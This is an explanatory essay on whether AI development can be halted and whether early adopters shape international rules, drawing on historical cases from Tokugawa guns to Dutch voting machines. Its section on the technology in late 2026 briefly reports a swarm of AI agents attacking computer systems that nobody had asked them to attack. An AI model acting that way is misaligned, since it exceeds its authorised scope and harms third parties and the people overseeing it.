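# Can AI development be halted, and does early adoption give states influence over later international rules?

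## What is being claimed, and what would count as halting AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing software or recognising objects in images. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and governments have argued over whether to slow or stop its development. Those who want it to continue often claim that nobody can stop AI, and that states which adopt it early will have more say over later international rules. Together, these claims are used to support the advice that states should adopt AI soon and use the head start to help write the rules. A state that follows this advice is an early adopter, meaning that it develops or uses a technology before most others do and before rules for it exist.

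### Who makes the claims

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a blunt version of the claim about rules: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The Trump administration released the plan on 23 July 2025 (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). The policy that follows focuses largely on exports. The United States is to sell its allies American hardware, models, software, applications and standards as a package, and to use its position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to counter Chinese influence. The three officials who signed the introduction take the race for granted, but do not argue in it that AI is unstoppable.

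The plan uses the word "standards" in more than one sense. In places it means a product that everybody builds on, as when the White House hopes that American models will become the "gold standard" worldwide. Elsewhere it means technical specifications that delegates agree on at organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union. Winning customers is different from persuading delegates to adopt a specification, and neither produces a treaty.

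Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary for policy at the US Defense Department (Axios, 2023), holds both claims in some form. She supplied her *Foreign Affairs* article, *AI Is Already at War* (Flournoy, 2023), for a Senate forum on AI and national security held on 6 December 2023 (*Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, 2023). In it she argues that "stopping American AI progress is impossible" because the mathematics is available everywhere, the skills have spread, and creativity and commercial gain strongly drive the research. She adds that trying to stop would be a mistake in any case, because China is working to overtake the United States.

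Those are separate objections, and the second is better supported. Elsewhere in the article, Flournoy expects lawmakers to "suspend or prohibit" a military AI application if it fails badly on the battlefield, so she does think governments can stop some uses of AI. She also discloses advisory roles at two companies that supply AI to the US military, Shield AI and Rhombus Power. Those roles don't make her wrong, but she gives only one sentence of argument for "impossible", which is little support for such a strong claim.

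She links early adoption to international rules through military power. She argues that the first armed force to adopt AI at scale would decide faster and on better information, and that a United States that fell behind could lose the military superiority on which the "rules-based international order" depends. She does not say that the first adopter gets to draft the rules on AI. She recommends pursuing those rules through talks with China, common norms among allies, and severe consequences for states that break them.

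Senator Schumer's office listed Flournoy under the name of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that later published a different case for haste. *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (CNAS, 2025) urges Washington to shape the norms for military AI now, because the foundations laid today could last for decades. A state could do that while adopting AI slowly. An early regulator is a state or bloc that makes domestic rules before most others, whether or not it leads in the technology. Evidence that early regulators gain influence does not show that early adopters do.

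Even admirers of the US lead in AI see a difficulty in turning it into international rules. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at CNAS, said in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that talk of "dominance" is hard to reconcile with asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry about depending on US cloud providers.

### What "cannot be stopped" means

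By the autumn of 2026, the claim that AI is unstoppable had often become a claim about the harm of stopping it. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), Trump did allow for some guardrails but wanted above all to keep the American lead. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that there could be no moratorium without losing the edge over China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Johnson was warning about the consequences of a moratorium, not saying that Congress could not impose one.

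Amodei goes further than either politician on this point, although he wants a slowdown and they do not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. These reasons mainly concern whether a halt is desirable. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

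"AI cannot be stopped" may mean that a halt would fail even if the leading states agreed on it, that no state can stop the others by stopping itself, or that a state could stop but would be worse off if it did. The second and third claims can be true even if the first is false, and most people who say "impossible" argue only for those two.

Critics reply that people choose whether to develop AI. In his newsletter, Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely rejects the 2019 claim by Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, that "technology happens because it is possible". Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, told the Carnegie Council that technology reflects deliberate decisions about what to build and who benefits. In an article that MIT summarises, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the word missing from the debate is "choice". An ethicist writing in Discover's *Is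 AI Dominance Inevitable?* says that the argument from inevitability pushes governments towards an arms race and away from arms control. If that is right, the belief that AI is inevitable helps to make it so, and the fact that no government has yet halted AI is weak evidence that none could.

The critics are right that people decide to build these systems, but this does not mean that many rival decision-makers can jointly decide not to. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, describes the problem well: each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to set a common pace.

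### The technology in late 2026

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust by training the model on data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers need compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to train and run them. Flournoy cites mathematics, skills and motives as reasons a halt is impossible, but omits compute, which is the part that a government can most easily find and count. The White House evidently thinks restricting compute can work to some degree, since the Action Plan calls for tighter export controls to keep advanced chips from adversaries.

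Some developers publish their models' trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, copy, alter and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist Dawn Song, in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, reports that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Amodei also describes an incident in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to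 attack. AI use has spread too. By July 2025, Sam Howell of CNAS was already describing AI as part of everyday life and accessible to nearly everyone. That November, CNAS wrote that armed forces were using it to process information and identify targets on battlefields from Ukraine to Gaza.

### Slowing, pausing, banning and withdrawing

A slowdown is development that continues at a deliberately reduced pace. Amodei asks for this, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training" but giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to check. The 1,171 employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for US support for an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public movement, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

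A halt is a stop to the development of more capable AI, called a pause if it has a set length and a ban if it has no end date. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

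The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban only on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. The statement would lift the ban once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Since nobody can say when, or whether, these conditions will be met, the proposal belongs with bans rather than pauses.

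A ban on AI development does not require withdrawal, which means removing a technology that people already use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Under the ban they propose, people could keep today's chatbots and go on finding uses for them, but the models would stop improving. How much could stay would depend on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. The better inspectors could tell harmless computing from forbidden training, the more harmless computing they could allow.

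It also matters which activity stops. A stop to research prevents developers from training stronger models but leaves existing products on sale. A stop to deployment lets companies train stronger models but not release them, so capability keeps growing out of public view. A stop to one military use can leave both research and commerce untouched. According to Flournoy, the Pentagon has forbidden AI in its nuclear command-and-control systems while trying to speed up adoption almost everywhere else. A ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, would likewise allow unlimited work on frontier models.

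Politicians and reporters confuse these proposals with one another. Amodei had asked for a slowdown and expressly ruled out a halt to training, but days later, in the same debate, Johnson rejected a moratorium. Arguments against a worldwide ban on research do not necessarily apply to a slower release schedule, and a successful ban on one weapon would not show that states could halt frontier development.

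### The rules that early adopters hope to shape

"International rules" covers several kinds of instrument, which differ in who makes them and in how much force they have.

| Kind of rule | How it comes about | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments negotiate a text, sign it and ratify it at home | The states that join |
| Customary international law | States act consistently and believe that the law requires or permits the act; no text is necessary | In general all states, apart from any that objected persistently while the rule was forming |
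| Political declaration | Governments publish a commitment and invite others to endorse it | Nobody in law; a state that breaks it pays in reputation |
| Technical standard | Experts from companies and national bodies agree on a specification, or one firm's design becomes the norm in the market | Nobody at first; a law, a contract or a dominant buyer can make it compulsory |

The best-known international text on military AI from the United States is a political declaration, so it is at the weaker end of this range. More than 50 countries have joined it.

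An early adopter could gain influence over such rules in four ways:

- Negotiators may write privileges into a treaty. A grandfather clause gives special status or rights to those who already had a capability by a set date.
- Practice may harden into customary law, if early users act and explain themselves while other states have no practice of their own to set against it.
- Companies from the leading state may control technical standards, through their expertise and patents or because so many customers already depend on their products.
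- A state whose participation the others need may block a rule, either by withholding consent where a forum decides by consensus or by staying outside a treaty that would achieve little without it.

### What would count as evidence

Neither claim depends on the other. States could halt frontier development by treaty, and those leading in AI might well secure the best terms. AI might also be unstoppable without early adoption bringing any influence. Anyone who holds both claims has to explain why influence over the rules is worth having if rules cannot restrain the technology. The natural and reasonable answer is that rules can govern how states use AI even where they cannot stop its development, but giving it means accepting that some restraint works.

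The claim that AI cannot be stopped would be weaker if states had given up earlier technologies with real military or commercial promise. Cases in which they gave up something useless prove little. The claim would be weaker still if frontier training turned out to need compute that inspectors can locate, and if a state could detect a rival's cheating in time to respond. It would be stronger if past restraint had lasted only until a rival wanted the technology, or if developers could reach the frontier with hardware small enough to hide. A halt that held for five years and then collapsed would show that AI can be stopped, but it might not satisfy Lifland, who thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown.

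The claim about influence holds if early adopters obtained terms that later adopters could not, and obtained them because they were early. The second part is hard to establish because states that lead in a new technology tend to be rich and powerful, and would have had a large say over the rules anyway. The most informative cases are therefore powerful states that adopted late, weaker states that adopted early, and states that shaped the rules for a technology they did not possess. A state that blocks a rule also exercises influence, but states are advised to adopt early so that they can help write the rules. A record made up mostly of vetoes would therefore support only part of the case for adopting early.

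## Have states and societies ever stopped a promising technology?

Critics of technological inevitability argue that people choose their technologies. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, agrees, but argues that competition makes some choices impossible to sustain. This is a better argument that AI cannot be stopped than most politicians offer, and Dafoe developed it as a doctoral student, long before the current AI race.

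### Why one refusal changes little

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Many historians and sociologists of technology reject it. When they look closely at how the bicycle or the aeroplane got its form, they find that people argued over rival designs and that the technology itself did not determine the result. In a February 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that scholars who work at such close range tend to miss the effect of military pressure. Wars are rare in any one decade, so a study of a single workshop or city seldom captures this pressure, although almost every society comes under it over several centuries.

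When a new technology appears, every group is at first free to ignore it. Then one group uses it and becomes richer or better armed. Its neighbours now have to adopt the technology too or lose resources to that group, and after enough rounds most of the surviving societies use it. Dafoe argues that technology only opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This can happen without a war, because leaders can foresee defeat and adopt early to avoid it. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad make the related argument that modern states get most of their technology from abroad and adopt it partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that their leaders push adoption harder when competition between states is more intense.

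Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought the country's gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns. Feudal lords still kept guns in their armouries and farmers fired them at wild boar, so Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan eventually lost the technology. But Japanese weapons did fall far behind. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, demanded trade and said he would return with more ships. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn the West's industrial techniques.

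Japan's refusal eventually failed, but it lasted two centuries, which is a very long time by the standards of AI policy. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea made this possible, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have faced the threat of invasion much sooner. No leading AI power has similar protection from the others.

The argument works well for a state that refuses a technology alone, but less well for states that refuse together, because competition can spread a technology only after somebody has built it. It also applies only to technologies that bring a real advantage, and leaders often find out late, or never, which those are. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which may leave societies more room to choose. Milner and Solstad's account also implies that the pressure to adopt can fall, since it ties that pressure to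 how fiercely states compete.

Dafoe makes a similar point about invention. Some of the key ideas behind today's AI existed long before they were useful, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment with these ideas, so somebody was bound to discover what they could do. One researcher's refusal would have delayed AI very little. But if the timing of AI's development depended on the price of computing, governments that could control access to computing might have changed that timing.

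### Technologies that nobody built

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, lists many useful technologies that societies delayed or abandoned. Such cases should be rare if competition were irresistible. Weavers had worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Governments planned or began other projects and then gave them up, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", Vietnam-era weather modification, and a bomb the physicist Edward Teller wanted to build, with some 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas also includes a few digital projects, such as a Soviet forerunner of the internet.

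These cases vary widely as evidence that societies can stop a promising technology. Nobody had thought of the flying shuttle, so nobody had decided against it. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and it is hard to think of a target that needed a bomb as large as Teller's. The sawmills are more interesting because investors were deterred by a ban that did not exist.

The atomic bomb is the strongest example on the list. By Maas's count, states pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, even though the weapon was known to work. South Africa dismantled bombs it had finished. But many of the other states that gave up programmes could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, and their restraint did not disarm the states that already had the bomb. These cases show that a state can turn down a decisive weapon when it has another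 way to feel safe.

States have since returned to several of the abandoned weapons. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, and Russia announced in 2018 that it was developing one. The United States also dropped Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to station missile interceptors in orbit, in the 1990s, but President Trump ordered work on space-based interceptors in January 2025. The decisions to stop were not permanent, but they delayed these weapons by decades, which may be all that a pause needs to achieve.

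Maas thinks we underestimate how often restraint happens. People remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that collapsed, but weapons that nobody built are barely documented, if at all. Hindsight also obscures restraint, because when a state turns down a promising technology over its risks, later observers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

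Maas is probably right about the direction of that bias, but his method is biased the other way. He searched for cases of restraint and did not count the promising technologies that states went on to build, so nobody can calculate from his list how often restraint succeeds. The motives for restraint are also hard to determine. Maas concedes that in some cases officials just thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that in others the cause was political instability or infighting. He writes in Verfassungsblog that restraint seems to have come from real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases".

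Electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States around 1900. Maas attributes their decline to culture, arguing that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Dafoe suspects that people overstate stories of this kind, and that the winning technology usually had the better balance of costs and benefits. If he is right, electric cars needed better batteries to compete, and their long absence is weak evidence that societies can refuse a promising technology.

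### Nuclear power in the United States

American nuclear power is a better-documented case, involving a civilian industry that was already making money. In the early 1970s, utilities ordered dozens of reactors. For more than thirty years from the late 1970s, they started no reactor that they went on to finish. They completed many of the plants already under construction and cancelled more than a hundred orders. The first reactor of the next generation, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, entered service in 2023, years late and far over budget.

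No law banned reactors in the United States, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975, kept adding safety requirements that made plants slower and more expensive to build. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made regulators stricter and the public more opposed to nuclear power. But orders had dried up before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and high interest rates raised the cost of projects that took ten years to complete. Historians cannot cleanly separate the effect of regulation from that of the industry's already weakening economics.

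The halt therefore applied only to new construction in the United States. Existing plants kept running and have supplied about a fifth of American electricity for decades. France built most of its reactors while American utilities were cancelling theirs, and China has since built dozens. The United States could accept building none while others continued because coal and gas produced the same electricity, and because no foreign power gained a military advantage from having more reactors.

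People who hope to stop AI can learn from this that a government can stop an industry from growing at home by raising costs until investors leave, without a world police force or even a ban. The rest of the economy kept growing in the meantime. But a government that believed its security depended on having the most reactors would hardly have let the Commission keep adding requirements.

### The atomic bomb and biological weapons

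Attempts by rivals to stop a weapon by agreement are closer to what an AI halt would require. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, dates modern attempts to 1945. Earlier rules had mostly covered the use of weapons in war, but after Hiroshima governments began trying to control who could possess a technology in peacetime.

The Baruch Plan was the first big attempt. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards, with inspectors to check for cheating. Violators would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and American stocks destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto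 or accept the strict monitoring and sanctions the plan depended on. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians still argue over whether either side meant its offer. Even if both were sincere, the order of the steps was a serious problem. The American proposal would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. The United States, under the Soviet proposal, would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Governments later agreed on test bans and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which limited the technology without abolishing it.

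By contrast, President Nixon renounced biological weapons on behalf of the United States in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty, although the country had a large programme and agents ready for use. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer such weapons. It therefore applies at much earlier stages than a rule on use would, and resembles a halt to development.

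The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union violated it by expanding a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors revealed the truth only around the end of the Cold War, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

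Trager still counts the convention as useful. Hardly any state now admits to having biological weapons, and a scientist who worked on them could not say so openly, which must hold back recruitment and the exchange of ideas. He grants that nobody can know what states would have built without the convention. It is an awkward model to copy, though, because states agreed to it easily when some powerful countries, including the United States, considered germs a poor weapon compared with others they already had. That also explains why the convention has no inspectors, since a rival's cheating seemed unlikely to decide a war. The later convention banning chemical weapons, which had proved more useful in battle, does include monitoring.

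Nixon gave up biological weapons he did not need, whereas Stalin refused to stop pursuing an atomic bomb he badly wanted. The American decision still shows that restraint is possible when it requires some sacrifice, since Washington scrapped a working arsenal while the Soviet Union kept and enlarged its own. The United States lost little because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that stopped work on frontier AI would need to know what could serve as a similar deterrent.

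### Rules written before a weapon's first use

States have sometimes regulated a weapon before seeing what it does, although people who claim that AI moves too fast for law often believe that states never do this. Three examples, which differ in period and outcome, are explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers.

Engineers first designed explosive bullets to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had a version that also exploded on contact with soft surfaces, including people. Russia offered to renounce it if others would, and in 1868 the St Petersburg Declaration banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grammes. The declaration had nineteen parties, all European, and at Britain's insistence it applied only to wars among them, so British troops could still use the bullets in the colonies. The ban has lasted within those limits. In the 1890s Britain began making bullets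 at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded in the body without exploding. Nobody had foreseen these in 1868, but critics said they broke the spirit of the declaration, and a peace conference at The Hague banned them in 1899. Britain did not accept the ban until 1907, complaining, with some justification, that its rivals wanted to deprive it of a useful weapon.

The same 1899 conference placed a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. Balloons were too inaccurate to be of much use, and delegates expected a better airship soon. By the next conference, in 1907, aircraft had arrived. France, Germany and Italy, which thought they were ahead in aviation, opposed renewing the ban. Britain, which had refused to ratify the first ban, now supported a second because aircraft threatened its command of the sea. The conference renewed the ban, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia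 were among the parties to the first ban that failed to ratify the second, according to Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, a survey by an American professor of military law. An Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers as a success. Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban in 1986 with the International Committee of the Red Cross, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross reminded them of the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Early in 1995 manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people, and governments began to take the issue seriously. Under pressure from Human Rights Watch and others, the Pentagon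 cancelled its research on blinding lasers and backed a ban. In October 1995 states added a ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts particular arms. By July 2024, 110 states had ratified the ban, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

States gave up little by banning blinding lasers. The weapons promised limited advantage on the battlefield, and the ban covers only lasers designed to blind. Armies kept their lasers for range-finding, guidance and communication, and the Pentagon insisted that accidental injuries from such equipment remain lawful.

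Scholars who have compared these cases conclude that even an early rule that fails gives later negotiators a template. The 1868 declaration stated that weapons should not cause needless suffering, a principle military lawyers still apply whenever the US armed forces adopt a new bullet. No power adopted the rules for air warfare that jurists drafted in 1923, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities, and a Tokyo court relied on them in 1963 when it judged the atomic attacks on Japan. States did not agree on treaty rules for attacking targets on land from the air until 1977.

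The history of bullets supports this well, because the old text visibly embarrassed the British government. The history of bombing supports it much less. Seventy-eight years and two world wars separate the balloon ban from the treaty of 1977, and the destruction of so many cities might have produced the same rules without any template. A theory that counts every later rule as a success for an earlier failure is also hard to refute. We cannot tell from three cases picked for their variety how often early regulation works, or whether the timing of a rule matters more than the value of the weapon. All three rules governed what soldiers could use in war, and none stopped laboratories from improving aircraft or lasers.

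States sometimes support limits on a weapon because they expect it to be powerful. Britain supported a ban on bombing because it feared that aircraft would be effective, and its rivals backed the ban on dum-dum bullets partly for the same reason. A state may favor a prohibition if it expects others to gain more from the technology, whatever it thinks of the humanitarian argument.

### Which weapons accept rules

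Watts tried to work out from several centuries of attempts to regulate weapons why some are easier to regulate than others. He proposes six relevant characteristics: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Because they concern weapons, they fit military AI better than the general-purpose models from which much of it may come, but they are useful for assessing both.

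Effectiveness matters most in whether states give up a weapon. They have seldom given up one that works, and they cling hardest to weapons that reach a previously unreachable enemy, as aircraft and submarines did, and to those that might win a war outright, such as nuclear weapons. AI seems to offer both advantages. Agents that find and exploit software flaws give armies access to systems they could not otherwise reach, and Flournoy expects AI to let commanders decide faster and on better information. Whether AI would win a war is unknown, but this may not matter to Watts's argument, because he attributes states' resistance to nuclear regulation to the advantage they perceive. Trump's statement that whoever wins with AI wins suggests that he perceives such an advantage in AI.

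A weapon's novelty has not consistently made states willing to restrict it. They accepted early limits on gas, germs and bombing from balloons, but resisted them for nuclear weapons and submarines. Watts takes from the weapons historian Robert O'Connell the idea that soldiers welcome weapons developed from familiar ones and distrust those that are not. An AI program that sorts surveillance images builds on equipment that armies have used for decades, so it will seem harmless to them. A system that chose its own objectives in a campaign would have no familiar predecessor, and officers might well want it banned.

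Weapons are easier to ban before anyone has fielded them. Much of military AI is therefore harder to restrain, since armed forces already use it to identify targets. By this criterion, superintelligence is a better candidate for prohibition than the targeting software now in service, although most diplomacy concerns weapons. Watts warns that the causal link between deployment and resistance to bans is "tenuous", because states may decide not to field a weapon when they already expect it to be unlawful.

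States have been quick to ban weapons whose wounds ordinary medicine cannot treat, such as those that injure with plastic fragments that do not show up on an X-ray. This test of medical compatibility barely applies to AI, which mostly directs bullets and explosives whose wounds surgeons already know how to treat. Campaigners therefore lack an argument that helped them against blinding lasers, which caused horrifying and incurable injuries.

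Watts defines disruptiveness as the power to overturn a military or social order. The medieval Church banned the crossbow, which threatened mounted nobles, and Britain repeatedly tried to outlaw the submarine, which threatened its navy. Both efforts failed, as nearly all such efforts have. In both cases, the dominant power of the day sponsored the ban because the weapon worried it. AI looks at least as disruptive, but the United States is both today's dominant power and the leader in AI, so it lacks that motive for a ban, at least while it expects to stay ahead.

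Notoriety is the most promising of the six for anyone who wants restraint. The campaign against landmines showed that public disgust can overcome armies' attachment to a weapon, even one they have fielded in large numbers. The movement to slow AI already has famous signatories and insiders willing to speak. But AI also helps people write letters and software, and it is harder to stigmatize a product that voters use every day than a landmine.

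By these criteria, AI's effectiveness and disruptiveness, which weigh heavily, make it hard to regulate, while its notoriety could make regulation easier. The effects of novelty and deployment depend on the kind of AI. Watts would not treat this as a forecast. He admits that politics, culture, timing and even personalities can outweigh a weapon's own characteristics. He also derived the six characteristics from the history they explain and has not tested them on new cases. His most useful qualification is that states may be able to limit how a weapon is used even when they cannot ban it. Every attempt to abolish bombers failed, for example, but the law now restricts what their crews may attack.

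### What AI has in common with the technologies that states gave up

High cost is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. Training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, so fewer parties would have to agree to stop. But Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that the expensive projects governments abandoned tended to have long, uncertain development and nothing profitable to sell along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, could earn nothing until it flew. AI companies sell each model while they train the next, and the revenue can help keep investors from losing patience. Maas adds that restraint came more easily where one institution controlled the technology, since a single decision could end it. No single institution controls AI, which several companies in at least two rival states are developing.

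AI is harder to hide than a germ laboratory but easier to hide than a reactor. Large data centres are difficult to conceal, but their outward appearance does not reveal what the computing inside is for. Negotiators would also have to define what they were banning. In 1868 they could define a banned bullet by its weight and write "400 grammes" into the text. The Hoover Institution puts ambiguous definitions first among the obstacles to regulating AI under international law, ahead of civilian uses, rivalry between states and verification. A limit on the amount of computing used to train a model would be the nearest equivalent to a weight limit, but it would need revision whenever developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing.

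AI differs most from biological weapons and blinding lasers in its military value. But in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers accepted limits on battleships, the ships they valued most. Trager mentions the treaty in a footnote, and it shows that his general rule, "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful", is too strong. The naval powers could count one another's ships, the limits applied to all of them, and each saved a great deal of money. The treaty held for little more than a decade, but it is a better precedent for an AI halt than the laser ban because its members gave up something they wanted.

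Civilian use has often protected military technologies from bans. When the United States proposed abolishing bombers in 1932, some governments objected that a country could convert its airliners, and the plan failed. Chemical weapons could be banned without closing the chemical industry, because a factory can make fertiliser or paint without making nerve gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an organisation with intrusive powers of inspection, and its members let inspectors into commercial plants. The military and civilian uses of frontier AI cannot currently be separated in this way. A general planning an attack may want the same model as a hospital or a software company, and a halt would stop the next version for all of them.

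## Have digital technologies been stopped, and can AI already in use be withdrawn?

The difficulty of stopping software, including frontier AI, depends on whether a government wants to keep knowledge from spreading, take a product off the market or forbid a particular use. People often assume that software is harder to stop than a weapon or a reactor because anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. Since 1990, however, governments have been much more successful at forbidding uses than at containing knowledge.

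### Strong encryption and file sharing

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra bit in its length doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Until the end of 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. Officials readily approved exports with 40-bit keys, which were weak enough to break. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered Americans a 128-bit version and most other people a 40-bit one. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one of the 40-bit keys in about eight days using idle time on ordinary workstations.

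US export controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for strongly encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so Zimmermann's supporters published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into working software. American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors. Federal judges also sided with Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who argued that publishing code was protected speech. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length once the products had undergone a technical review.

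The controls did hold back a product, although people usually tell this story as a plain defeat for the government. For several years most people outside North America browsed the web with encryption that a determined student could break. The weak keys outlasted the rules, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into falling back on them. The United States had slowed a digital technology by regulating the few companies that supplied most of the world's browsers, but this also made everyone somewhat less secure.

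Napster, an American service launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster's servers held the index of who had what. Record companies sued, federal courts ordered Napster to block copyrighted songs, and Napster shut down the service in July 2001. Its users moved to systems without a central index. Programmers at a subsidiary of the internet company AOL had released one of these, Gnutella, in March 2000. AOL took it down within about a day, but people had already copied it, and other programmers soon wrote compatible software. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, another file-sharing company, which then stopped distributing its program, but the copies already on people's computers kept working.

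The courts closed Napster permanently, which was easy because all its users depended on servers that one company ran. File sharing survived, and became less common among music listeners only later, when legal services such as Spotify became more convenient. Economists disagree about how much of the decline those services caused.

### Voting machines and facial recognition

By 2006 about nine in ten Dutch voters used electronic voting machines. That October a campaign group called We Don't Trust Voting Computers showed on television that it could swap the chips in a common model within minutes to make the machine miscount. Investigators also found that radio signals from some machines could reveal how a person had voted. The government withdrew its approval of the machines and in 2008 decided to return to paper ballots and red pencils, which Dutch voters still use.

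Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that the voting machines some two million people had used in the 2005 federal election were unconstitutional, because citizens could not check the count without specialist knowledge. The judges did not rule out machines that would allow such a check, but Germany has not used any in federal elections since. Ireland bought about 7,500 voting machines and tried some of them in 2002. Two years later an independent commission said it could not vouch for their accuracy and secrecy, and the government put them in storage. It abandoned the project in 2009, having spent more than €50 million, and in 2012 sold the machines for scrap at about €9 each.

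These three countries stopped one use of the technology, and the reversals have lasted for more than fifteen years. The knowledge remains, and Brazil and India still vote by machine. But the reversals were unusually easy to sustain. The state runs elections, so it was the only customer. Paper worked well enough, and the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes was missing because no country loses anything when its neighbour counts votes faster.

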